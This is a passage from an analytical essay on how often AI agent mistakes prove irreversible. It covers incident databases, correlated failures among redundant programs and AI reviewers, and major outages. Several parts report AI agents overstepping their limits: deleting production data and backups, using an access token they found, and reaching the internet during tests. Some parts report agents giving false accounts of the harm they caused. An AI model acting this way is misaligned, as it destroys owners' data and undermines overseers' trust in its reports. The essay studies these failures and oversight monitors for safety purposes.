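None of the five incidents clearly met all three requirements, and AI may not have been responsible for the one with the most lasting loss. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, however, a single command deleted both the data and the backups the owner was relying on, so the same action caused the high impact and made the loss seem irreversible. The losses could be reversed only because there was a copy that the owner did not control.

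The police tip shows a connection in the opposite direction. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, which prevented harm but also meant that none of them could notice it and ask about it. A mistake with no visible effect can easily stay hidden for months, whereas PocketOS's founder was publicly complaining to Railway within minutes. Hidden mistakes may therefore be less damaging than average, but the few that do a lot of damage could be very hard to repair.

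### Why incident collections cannot settle the correlation

The next step is to code hundreds of incidents in the same way and count how often the requirements occur together. Several collections are large enough for this, but a mistake has to pass through a series of filters before it appears in one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it, and then a database has to pick up the report and find that it fits its definition. The biases at each stage multiply. If a dramatic failure has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and a quiet one has a 50 per cent chance, about 53 per cent of dramatic failures would reach the database, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of quiet ones. Dramatic failures would be overrepresented relative to quiet ones by a factor of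 34.

Hidden mistakes are the most likely to be missing from these records, and they are part of what the estimate has to cover. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slowly accumulating harms rarely produce a single reportable event. Even a developer with full records can miss a mistake until someone searches for it. The earliest break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026, and Anthropic began the review that uncovered the break-ins on July 23.

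Researchers then remove more cases on purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two databases and kept 695 incidents. One of its rules excluded any case in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. That rule makes sense for a study of how failures happen, but it removes cases in which a safeguard worked. In May 2026, for instance, danniel-porto posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* on Railway's forum, saying that an agent had erased a database with no backup. The reply pointed out that the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded". Railway's agent only proposes destructive changes until a user approves them, so nothing had been deleted. An estimate of how often people stop a dangerous error has to include events like this.

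*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent of cases were unrecoverable, with 23 per cent causing total loss and 17 per cent partial loss. That is 50 times the 0.8 per cent of actions that Anthropic's study classed as irreversible. The gap shows the effect of the filtering described above, since the higher figure comes from harm bad enough for someone to report and the lower one from ordinary actions, most of which went well. The figures therefore do not contradict each other, but an estimate that puts either one into the formula would describe only the kind of event it was drawn from.

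The same analysis suggests that many errors go unnoticed, at least by the agent. Where the reports included the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. But users had little reason to post about an error if the agent admitted it immediately and they restored the files from a backup, so the true share of unnoticed errors could be much lower.

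### How selection changes a correlation

Leaving out minor cases shrinks the sample and can also create an apparent connection between two features or hide a real one. Suppose there are 10,000 mistakes, of which 10 per cent are high-impact and 10 per cent irreversible, and the two features are independent. A broad database includes every mistake with at least one of these features. A dramatic database includes half of the mistakes with both features, 1 per cent of those with only one and 0.1 per cent of the rest.

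| | All mistakes | Broad database | Dramatic database |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact and irreversible | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| High-impact only | 900 | 900 | 9 |
| Irreversible only | 900 | 900 | 9 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 | about 8 |
| Share of high-impact mistakes that are irreversible | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| Share of other mistakes that are irreversible | 10% | 100% | 53% |

High-impact mistakes look far easier to repair than other mistakes in the broad database, but harder to repair in the dramatic one. Neither pattern exists in the underlying set of mistakes, so a sceptic and a critic could each find a database that supports their view.

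The broad database gives one correct figure, the 10 per cent of high-impact mistakes that are irreversible, and this is the share the chain rule needs. It is correct because the database recorded every high-impact mistake, whether or not someone repaired the damage. Selecting cases for impact therefore doesn't distort this share, but favouring the high-impact cases that ended worse does.

Real collections are probably selective in that way, because a company that restores its data within an hour seldom makes the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that data of this kind typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. Reporting habits also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that public attention to AI will raise the number of reports while growing familiarity lowers it, and says that underreporting probably has a much larger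 effect.

Statistical methods can show how little the collected cases establish, but they cannot restore the missing ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which allow the unreported cases to be anything at all. Applied to a simple share, they work as follows. If p is the share of reported high-impact mistakes that were irreversible, and ρ is the fraction of all high-impact mistakes that went unreported, the true share lies between

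p(1 − ρ) and p(1 − ρ) + ρ

If p is 40 per cent and half of the mistakes go unreported, the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. If nine in ten go unreported, it could be anywhere from 4 to 94 per cent, so the reports provide almost no information about it.

The paper also recommends the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden third factor would have to be to explain a connection entirely. For an observed risk ratio RR, meaning how many times more common one thing is when the other is present, the formula is

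E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If irreversible damage were three times as common among high-impact mistakes as among others, the E-value would be about 5.4, meaning that a hidden factor would have to be associated with both features by a risk ratio of at least 5.4 to fully explain the association. The E-value helps judge whether high impact causes irreversibility, but the risk estimate doesn't depend on this, because a common cause such as a broad access token also raises the joint probability.

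### Errors in the records themselves

Incidents that do reach a database can be recorded with the wrong outcome. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and summarises them with AI. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered everything. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, but AWS restored it a day after the deletion. Anyone coding reversibility from these entries would get both cases wrong, and both errors would make the requirements look more closely connected than they were.

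The errors arise because news of a loss comes out at once, while recovery takes days and attracts less coverage. A database built from early reports will therefore overstate how often damage is irreversible, especially for the large losses that journalists rush to cover.

Deciding what caused an incident is harder still. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 incidents involving AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and had AI models label them. In a check of 72 incidents, a second set of labels matched the first in 66 cases on whether an attacker was present, but in only 55 on the root cause. An estimate for mistakes needs the root cause to distinguish a missing fact from a trained habit. If labellers disagree on nearly a quarter of cases, an analyst's choice of labels could noticeably change the estimate.

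Cases in a collection may also repeat each other. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a single product can generate many incidents, so ten reports of deleted databases might all come from one badly designed command. Those reports would count as ten examples of the requirements occurring together but provide evidence about only one setting.

### What data would settle it

A useful dataset would record every mistake whose impact exceeded a threshold, including those that someone repaired within the hour. For each case it would give the damage, the time until someone noticed, the time until the damage stopped, and what remained lost a month later. It would also describe the setting: what the agent's credentials could reach, whether a command took effect immediately, and whether the same credentials could delete the backups. An analyst could then calculate the two conditional shares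 directly and check whether a few risky settings account for them.

AI developers and the firms that use their systems already hold much of this information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly contain high-level facts. Developers, by contrast, can collect detailed records of their own systems. The paper also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Such a rule helps here only if it also covers incidents whose damage was later repaired. Otherwise the official reports would have the same bias as a database of dramatic incidents.

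*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends logging near misses, which are failures that somebody catches before the system acts on them, and cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example. Firms may not want to publish evidence of their own errors, but an outside auditor could count the cases and release only the totals.

A developer can search complete logs on a very large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched that many transcripts for cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. Searching for damaging mistakes would be harder, because the harm often appears only in the customer's systems. If a model deleted a customer's data, the developer's transcript would show the command and the hosting company would know whether a copy survived, so someone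 would have to combine the two records.

Fifty high-impact mistakes could be enough to distinguish a worrying share of irreversible ones from a very small share, provided that the cases came from a representative range of firms and that nobody had chosen them for their outcome. If one high-impact mistake in ten were irreversible, a complete record of 50 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one irreversible case. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the record would very probably contain none.

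Experiments can supply some of the missing cases without anyone having to wait for real losses. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* recorded for each trial whether the agent changed the data and whether the loss was permanent, so it counted the harmless trials too. Agents caused some loss in 1,579 trials, and in 839 of those (53 per cent) they removed every object in the test database. Deleting everything is easy in a small test database, so the figure should not be applied to a company with millions of records in separate systems.

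The trials also show that searching logs for dangerous commands, such as those containing the word "delete", can miss data losses. In 63 of those 1,579 cases, no successful command matched the researchers' list of destructive ones. Nearly all of these losses came from ordinary write commands that replaced the data, or from commands affecting the whole server.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilds real incidents so that agents can run through them repeatedly. It produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. In one check, an independent rebuild led to harm in 11 of 30 sessions, compared with 11 of 33 in the original study. About two-thirds of the sessions therefore ended without harm, even in a setting known to have produced an incident, and in real life nobody would have reported them. Repeated runs can show how often the three requirements occur together in a given setting, such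 as one where an agent's token also gives access to the backups, but estimating how many agents work in such a setting requires records from firms.

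## Testing whether the safeguards fail independently

Once a mistake has begun, the sceptic relies on two barriers. Somebody has to notice it and stop it, and if they are too late, backups or outside help have to repair the damage. Each barrier may have several layers, such as a second AI model that reviews the first one's work. As with the nuclear engineers' pumps, the chance that every layer fails equals the product of their failure rates only if they fail independently. Computer scientists have tested for independence in software and, more recently, in AI models.

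### Twenty-seven programs for one job

N-version programming builds backups into software. Several people separately write programs to do the same job, every version runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They used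 different tests for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching doesn't explain the result, because the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

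About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. It is also possible that ordinary testing catches one-off slips but misses common misconceptions.

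The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, but not that they are useless.

### Why separate work can still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programmers who never speak to each other can still produce programs that fail together. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

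P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the separate failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Take two equally common types of input, one on which programs fail with a probability of 0.19 and one on which they fail with a probability of 0.01. The average failure rate is 0.10, so multiplication predicts a joint rate of 0.010. The true joint rate is

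(0.19² + 0.01²) / 2 = 0.0181

or 81 per cent higher. When the first program fails, the input is of the hard type 95 per cent of the time, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 0.10 to 0.181. With a third program the gap widens. All three fail on 0.34 per cent of inputs, compared with a predicted 0.1 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to people or AI models that review an agent's work. Almost any reviewer will question a command to delete a folder called "customers", but a command that looks sensible and is dangerous because a record is out of date is hard for all of them to catch. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors on average may therefore catch far fewer of the errors that another reviewer has missed.

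Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an invented case in which the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and a few inputs are much harder than the rest. A majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate roughly a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures. On an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions even makes a wrong majority more likely.

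The result is an average over programs chosen at random, and a particular pair can fail together less often. Suppose one reviewer misses 19 per cent of type A errors and 1 per cent of type B, while another has the opposite weakness. Each misses 10 per cent overall, but both miss the same error only 0.19 per cent of the time, about a fifth of the 1 per cent we would get by multiplying their overall rates. This supports the sceptic, but only if someone has deliberately chosen reviewers with different weaknesses and checked that the weaknesses do differ.

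Testing whether safeguards fail independently becomes impractical when the claimed failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A joint failure that happens once in a billion runs will probably not appear in a million tests, whether or not the programs are independent.

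### Do AI models make the same errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 language models and 14,042 questions, the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

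Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for these connections. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so models from different suppliers don't necessarily fail independently.

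Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because unrelated models can give the same plausible wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models in the study to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. The correction helps show how similar two models are, but it matters less for a safety estimate, because the safeguards fail together whenever every reviewer accepts the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

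Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one model marks another's work. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't make two models look alike merely because both are usually right. They used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

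Nine models then acted as judges, marking written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51. Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as correct.

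Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and do not claim to have established the cause. If the trend holds, it weakens one of the sceptic's arguments, because better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Similarly, shared failures made up more of the total in the better pumps.

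Later studies found shared errors in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between the models arises because unexpected events make most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but such events affect human forecasters too.

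*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Six leading models had an average error correlation of 0.44 on one test set. A standard formula converts a correlation into the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For these six, the formula gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent judges. Choosing judges from different providers made almost no difference. But a leading model and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) had an average correlation of only 0.07, so such a pair is also equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. The pair would not necessarily give better verdicts, because the formula doesn't account for accuracy and the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test.

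Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the 1986 specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

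That comparison understates the overlap, because it counts an input once no matter how many programs fail on it. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents made the same geometrical error. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they tested the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

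Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been about 0.3. A critic can fairly say that voting helped far less than independence would predict, though a sceptic can fairly reply that it did help.

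*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so asking the same model to try again in another language or with a different prompt is a weak second check.

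Shared errors are less common in some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' English translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of the 150 passages in which reviewers found a major error, 132 had one in only one model's version, and none had one in all four. The reviewers checked only translations flagged by a statistical measure, which left out 322 of the 600 versions of those passages, so they may have missed some shared errors. Even so, the result fits the idea that models used as reviewers can have different weaknesses.

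### What a second model adds

None of these correlations can go directly into the sceptic's calculation. The estimate needs the chance that a second model misses an error that the first has made. Suppose the second model works out its own answer and raises an alarm if the two differ. It then misses an error only if it makes the same one:

P(miss) = P(second model wrong, given first wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

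Suppose that two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, and that each question has three wrong options. The second model misses an error by the first when it chooses the same wrong option. If the models were independent and chose among the wrong options at random, the second would miss 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3 per cent, of the first one's errors. Now suppose instead that the second model is wrong on 40 per cent (an invented figure) of the questions the first got wrong, and that they choose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of those, as on the leaderboard. The second model would then miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, of the first one's errors. That is about seven times as many as if the models were independent, but the second model would still catch about three errors in four.

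Checking is sometimes easier than doing the work. A model that couldn't have written a program may still be able to run it and see that it fails. An estimate based on the correlation between two models' own answers would then overstate how often the reviewer misses an error.

Many mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense depend on a fact that the AI system never had. Even two very different models may approve the same harmful action if they read the same incomplete record. A reviewer with different information can therefore help more than one with a different design. For instance, before an agent deletes a storage volume, a simple program could check with the hosting company whether any other copy exists.

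How the system handles disagreement also matters. In a majority vote, two models with the same error outvote one that is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Under a rule like this, a single correct model can stop an action. But the rule causes more false alarms and works only where stopping is safe, which rules out shutting down a power grid whenever two programs disagree.

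### When a failure also blocks the repair

A fault that nobody stops in time may still do no lasting harm if people can repair the damage. The sceptic's estimate of the chance of repair usually comes from ordinary faults, in which the repair tools still work. Two large outages show how one error can both cause damage and disable those tools. Neither involved an AI agent, but both began with an honest error in routine work.

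On October 4, 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram disappeared from the internet for more than six hours, the Uptime Institute reported. Facebook (2021) attributed the outage to a maintenance command that was meant to assess the capacity of the network connecting its data centres but disconnected all of them. A bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could then no longer reach the data centres. The servers were designed to stop advertising their location to the internet when this happened, because it could mean their own connection was unhealthy, and they did so.

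The engineers then found that they couldn't connect to the data centres either. The normal network was down, and so was the out-of-band route, a separate connection for emergencies. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where physical security and equipment designed to resist tampering slowed them down. An estimate of the repair time based on faults that engineers could fix remotely would have been far too short.

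Facebook had prepared for part of the recovery through "storm drills", in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Engineers used that experience to restore the services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. They had never practised losing the whole network between data centres.

The second error came from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes its July 19, 2024 update as part of regular operations. The company's account, reprinted in Intelligent Tech Channels, says a bug in its checking program let a faulty file pass. CrowdStrike released the file because it trusted that program and because earlier updates of the same kind had worked. The checking program's failure therefore weakened the next safeguard,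 since people saw less reason to test a file that had already passed.

The file made Windows crash. More than eight million computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer that crashes each time it starts may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file, and then somebody has to repair it in person. The software's privileged position inside Windows made a small error both very damaging and harder to fix remotely. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of installations of the affected type were online again by July 24 and about 99 per cent by July 29, leaving a gap close to normal weekly variation.

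Both companies recovered, so neither case met all three requirements at the scale of the firm. The cases are evidence that a single cause can both do damage and make it hard to repair, but not that such a cause often leads to permanent loss.

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, looked for such failures more systematically. They collected news stories and company reports on 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 to find out why these happened even though the services had plenty of spare equipment. They argue that to recover, a service has to detect the fault, switch to the backup, and have a backup that works. They found examples of failure at each step.

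In one Amazon outage, several data servers lost contact with a failed server and all began to leak memory, because they ran the same software. A bug in the monitoring system kept it from detecting the leak. In other cases, backup generators failed to start, or the main and reserve network switches failed together. Power failures and natural disasters tended to cause the longest outages, partly because they often hit the backup systems too.

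Recovery can also add to the damage. When a service comes back, millions of waiting users may reconnect at once and bring it down again. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) attributes an earlier outage of about two and a half hours to an automated repair system that replaced faulty settings in temporary storage with copies from the permanent store. This worked until the permanent store itself contained a faulty setting, and the system then did much more damage than it fixed.

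Gunawi and colleagues identified 340 causes of outages, with some outages having more than one. Of these causes, 102 were failures of networks, power, storage, servers or other hardware, for which services normally keep spares. This 30 per cent can't be treated as the failure rate of recovery, because calculating that rate requires counting the times a spare took over smoothly, which leave no outage to report. The cause of 355 of the outages was unknown. The study is therefore good evidence that backup systems fail together in many different ways, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

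### Cutting the links by design

Sceptics can reply that these links are not inevitable. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways components could fail together and then changing the design. Firms that use AI agents can do the same, and four measures are especially relevant.

| Measure | Link it cuts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | A wrong command causes permanent loss at once | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
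| Backups under separate credentials | Whatever destroys the data can also destroy the backups | The backup is faulty, or the agent finds the credentials |
| Staged release | One error reaches everybody at the same time | The fault appears only later or at full scale |
| Human confirmation | The agent acts before anyone can object | The person lacks the same fact as the agent |

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, gives people time to notice a wrong command. There is little evidence yet from real use, because Railway introduced the wait for agents' commands only after the PocketOS incident. The wait can help only if it covers every way of destroying the data and the agent doesn't have permission to cancel the delay.

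The best evidence for separate credentials comes from PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, which both recovered their data from copies that the agent's command could not reach. Two successes don't establish a success rate, and the outages that Gunawi and colleagues collected show that a backup can fail when someone needs it. Firms therefore have to practise restoring their data. They also need old copies, because a backup that updates every minute will soon include any wrong entry. If staff usually take a month to discover such errors, keeping copies for a week is not enough.

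Separation can also slow repairs. Facebook found that its security measures delayed its own engineers, although it considered the everyday protection worth the delay. Its emergency network, which was meant to be a separate way in, went down with everything else. A drill in which engineers switch off one of two routes is better evidence that the routes are independent than a diagram that shows them as separate.

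Staged release limits how much damage an error can do before anyone sees it. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of the eight million computers first, and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added deployment layers and further acceptance checks. The same method can work for an agent's actions. An agent changing prices for 10,000 customers could change ten, wait for a check and then continue.

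Software updates were the most common known cause of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues collected, and some updates that had passed testing failed in the full system. Releasing an update to a small number of real machines first can expose such faults. But it won't expose a fault that depends on the date, such as the leap-day bug that caused one of the outages, because every machine reaches February 29 at almost the same time. It also won't expose a fault that appears only under the load of the whole system, or one that takes longer to appear than the first stage lasts.

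Human confirmation has a mixed record. It saved one Railway user's data, but Alexey Grigorev approved a destructive command without knowing what made it dangerous. Confirmation requests could reduce this problem if they came from the hosting system and listed how many records and backups the command would destroy, because the person would then have information that the agent may not have had. A summary written by the agent would probably repeat the agent's error.

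Improving even one safeguard can greatly lower the estimate. In the earlier example of a common cause, about 1,252 mistakes in a million were unrecoverable, nearly all of them in the risky setting where an agent could reach both live data and backups. Suppose the firm moves its backups out of the agent's reach, and the chance of irreversible damage in that setting falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The total falls to about 27 in a million, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before and people stop no more of them.

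This assumes that the separation always holds. An agent could find the password to a backup, just as the one at PocketOS found its access token. If the separation fails in one case in ten, and the chance of irreversible damage returns to 0.5 in those cases, the total is about 150 instead of 27. More than four-fifths of the remaining risk would then come from failures of the separation. A firm can look for these failures before an accident by searching for stray credentials and trying to delete a test backup with the agent's own permissions.

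## Finding the settings where the requirements are met together

In the earlier example of a common cause, nearly all the unrecoverable mistakes were among the 1 per cent that happened where an AI agent could reach both the live data and the backups. An average over all mistakes hides such a setting, and a firm that waits for an accident to reveal it may find out too late. The best-known attempt to recognise dangerous settings in advance comes from the sociology of industrial accidents.

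### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident however careful their operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare. Two features make a system prone to them. One is interactive complexity, where the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack for pausing the process or replacing a failed part.

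His main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. A maintenance tag covered another light that would have shown that valves on the backup water supply were closed. The operators concluded from their instruments that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. These faults were each minor and became dangerous only in combination.

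In the loss formula, complexity lengthens the time to notice a fault, and tight coupling increases the damage done before anyone can stop it. Perrow's two features therefore help identify mistakes that are too fast or too hidden to stop, but they are little help in assessing the other two requirements. A payroll system can be complex and tightly coupled, for example, yet its errors are usually easy to correct. Finding settings that meet all three requirements also involves assessing how much damage the system could do and whether anyone could repair that damage.

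Perrow charted industries by how complex and how tightly coupled they were. Most factories were simple and loosely coupled. Universities were complex, but loose enough to leave time for correcting errors, and dams were tightly coupled but simple. He put nuclear plants, genetic engineering and military early-warning systems in the most dangerous corner, for systems that were both complex and tightly coupled. The last two closely match the two exceptions that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind made four decades later to their view that AI mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm.

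Perrow's critics object that he gave no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst can always call a system complex after it has failed. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins also questioned Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had at first made the same error, but nobody passed the lesson on effectively. If poor communication was the real cause, the accident was not inevitable, because better management could have prevented it.

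### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied hazardous organisations that had very few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" kept spare staff and equipment, trained constantly, let junior people halt an operation, and rewarded anyone who reported an error. In one often-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted the airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

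This research shows that complexity and tight coupling don't make frequent accidents inevitable. But the group chose organisations that were already succeeding, so it could not say how many others had followed the same practices and failed. A carrier crew can also learn from small errors over thousands of routine landings, while people who use AI to develop a new technology have no such routine.

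The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in the archives and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, although the armed forces' money, discipline and record of no accidental nuclear explosions had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. He also found that military organisations often played down their errors, which made it harder to learn from them.

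One of his cases shows how a safeguard can fail together with the thing it protects. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost the radar and the backup observer at the same moment, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

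A sceptic can fairly point out that none of these incidents led to war. Sagan's evidence that safeguards share causes of failure is stronger than his evidence of how close any one incident came to disaster. His evidence gives a reason to distrust calculations that multiply the failure rates of separate military safeguards, but it doesn't provide an alternative figure.

### Mirror life

The first exception that Shah and colleagues name is scientific research, where an AI system might develop something harmful without realising it. Their example is mirror life, which they say an AI system could have created without knowing the danger if scientists had not already warned about it.

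Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses almost only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules and could reproduce. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one.

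Reversed handedness alone might meet all three requirements. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations. WHO warns that mirror bacteria might therefore cause life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most antibiotics depend on handedness too. New drugs and vaccines for people should be possible, though very hard to produce and distribute in time. Protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

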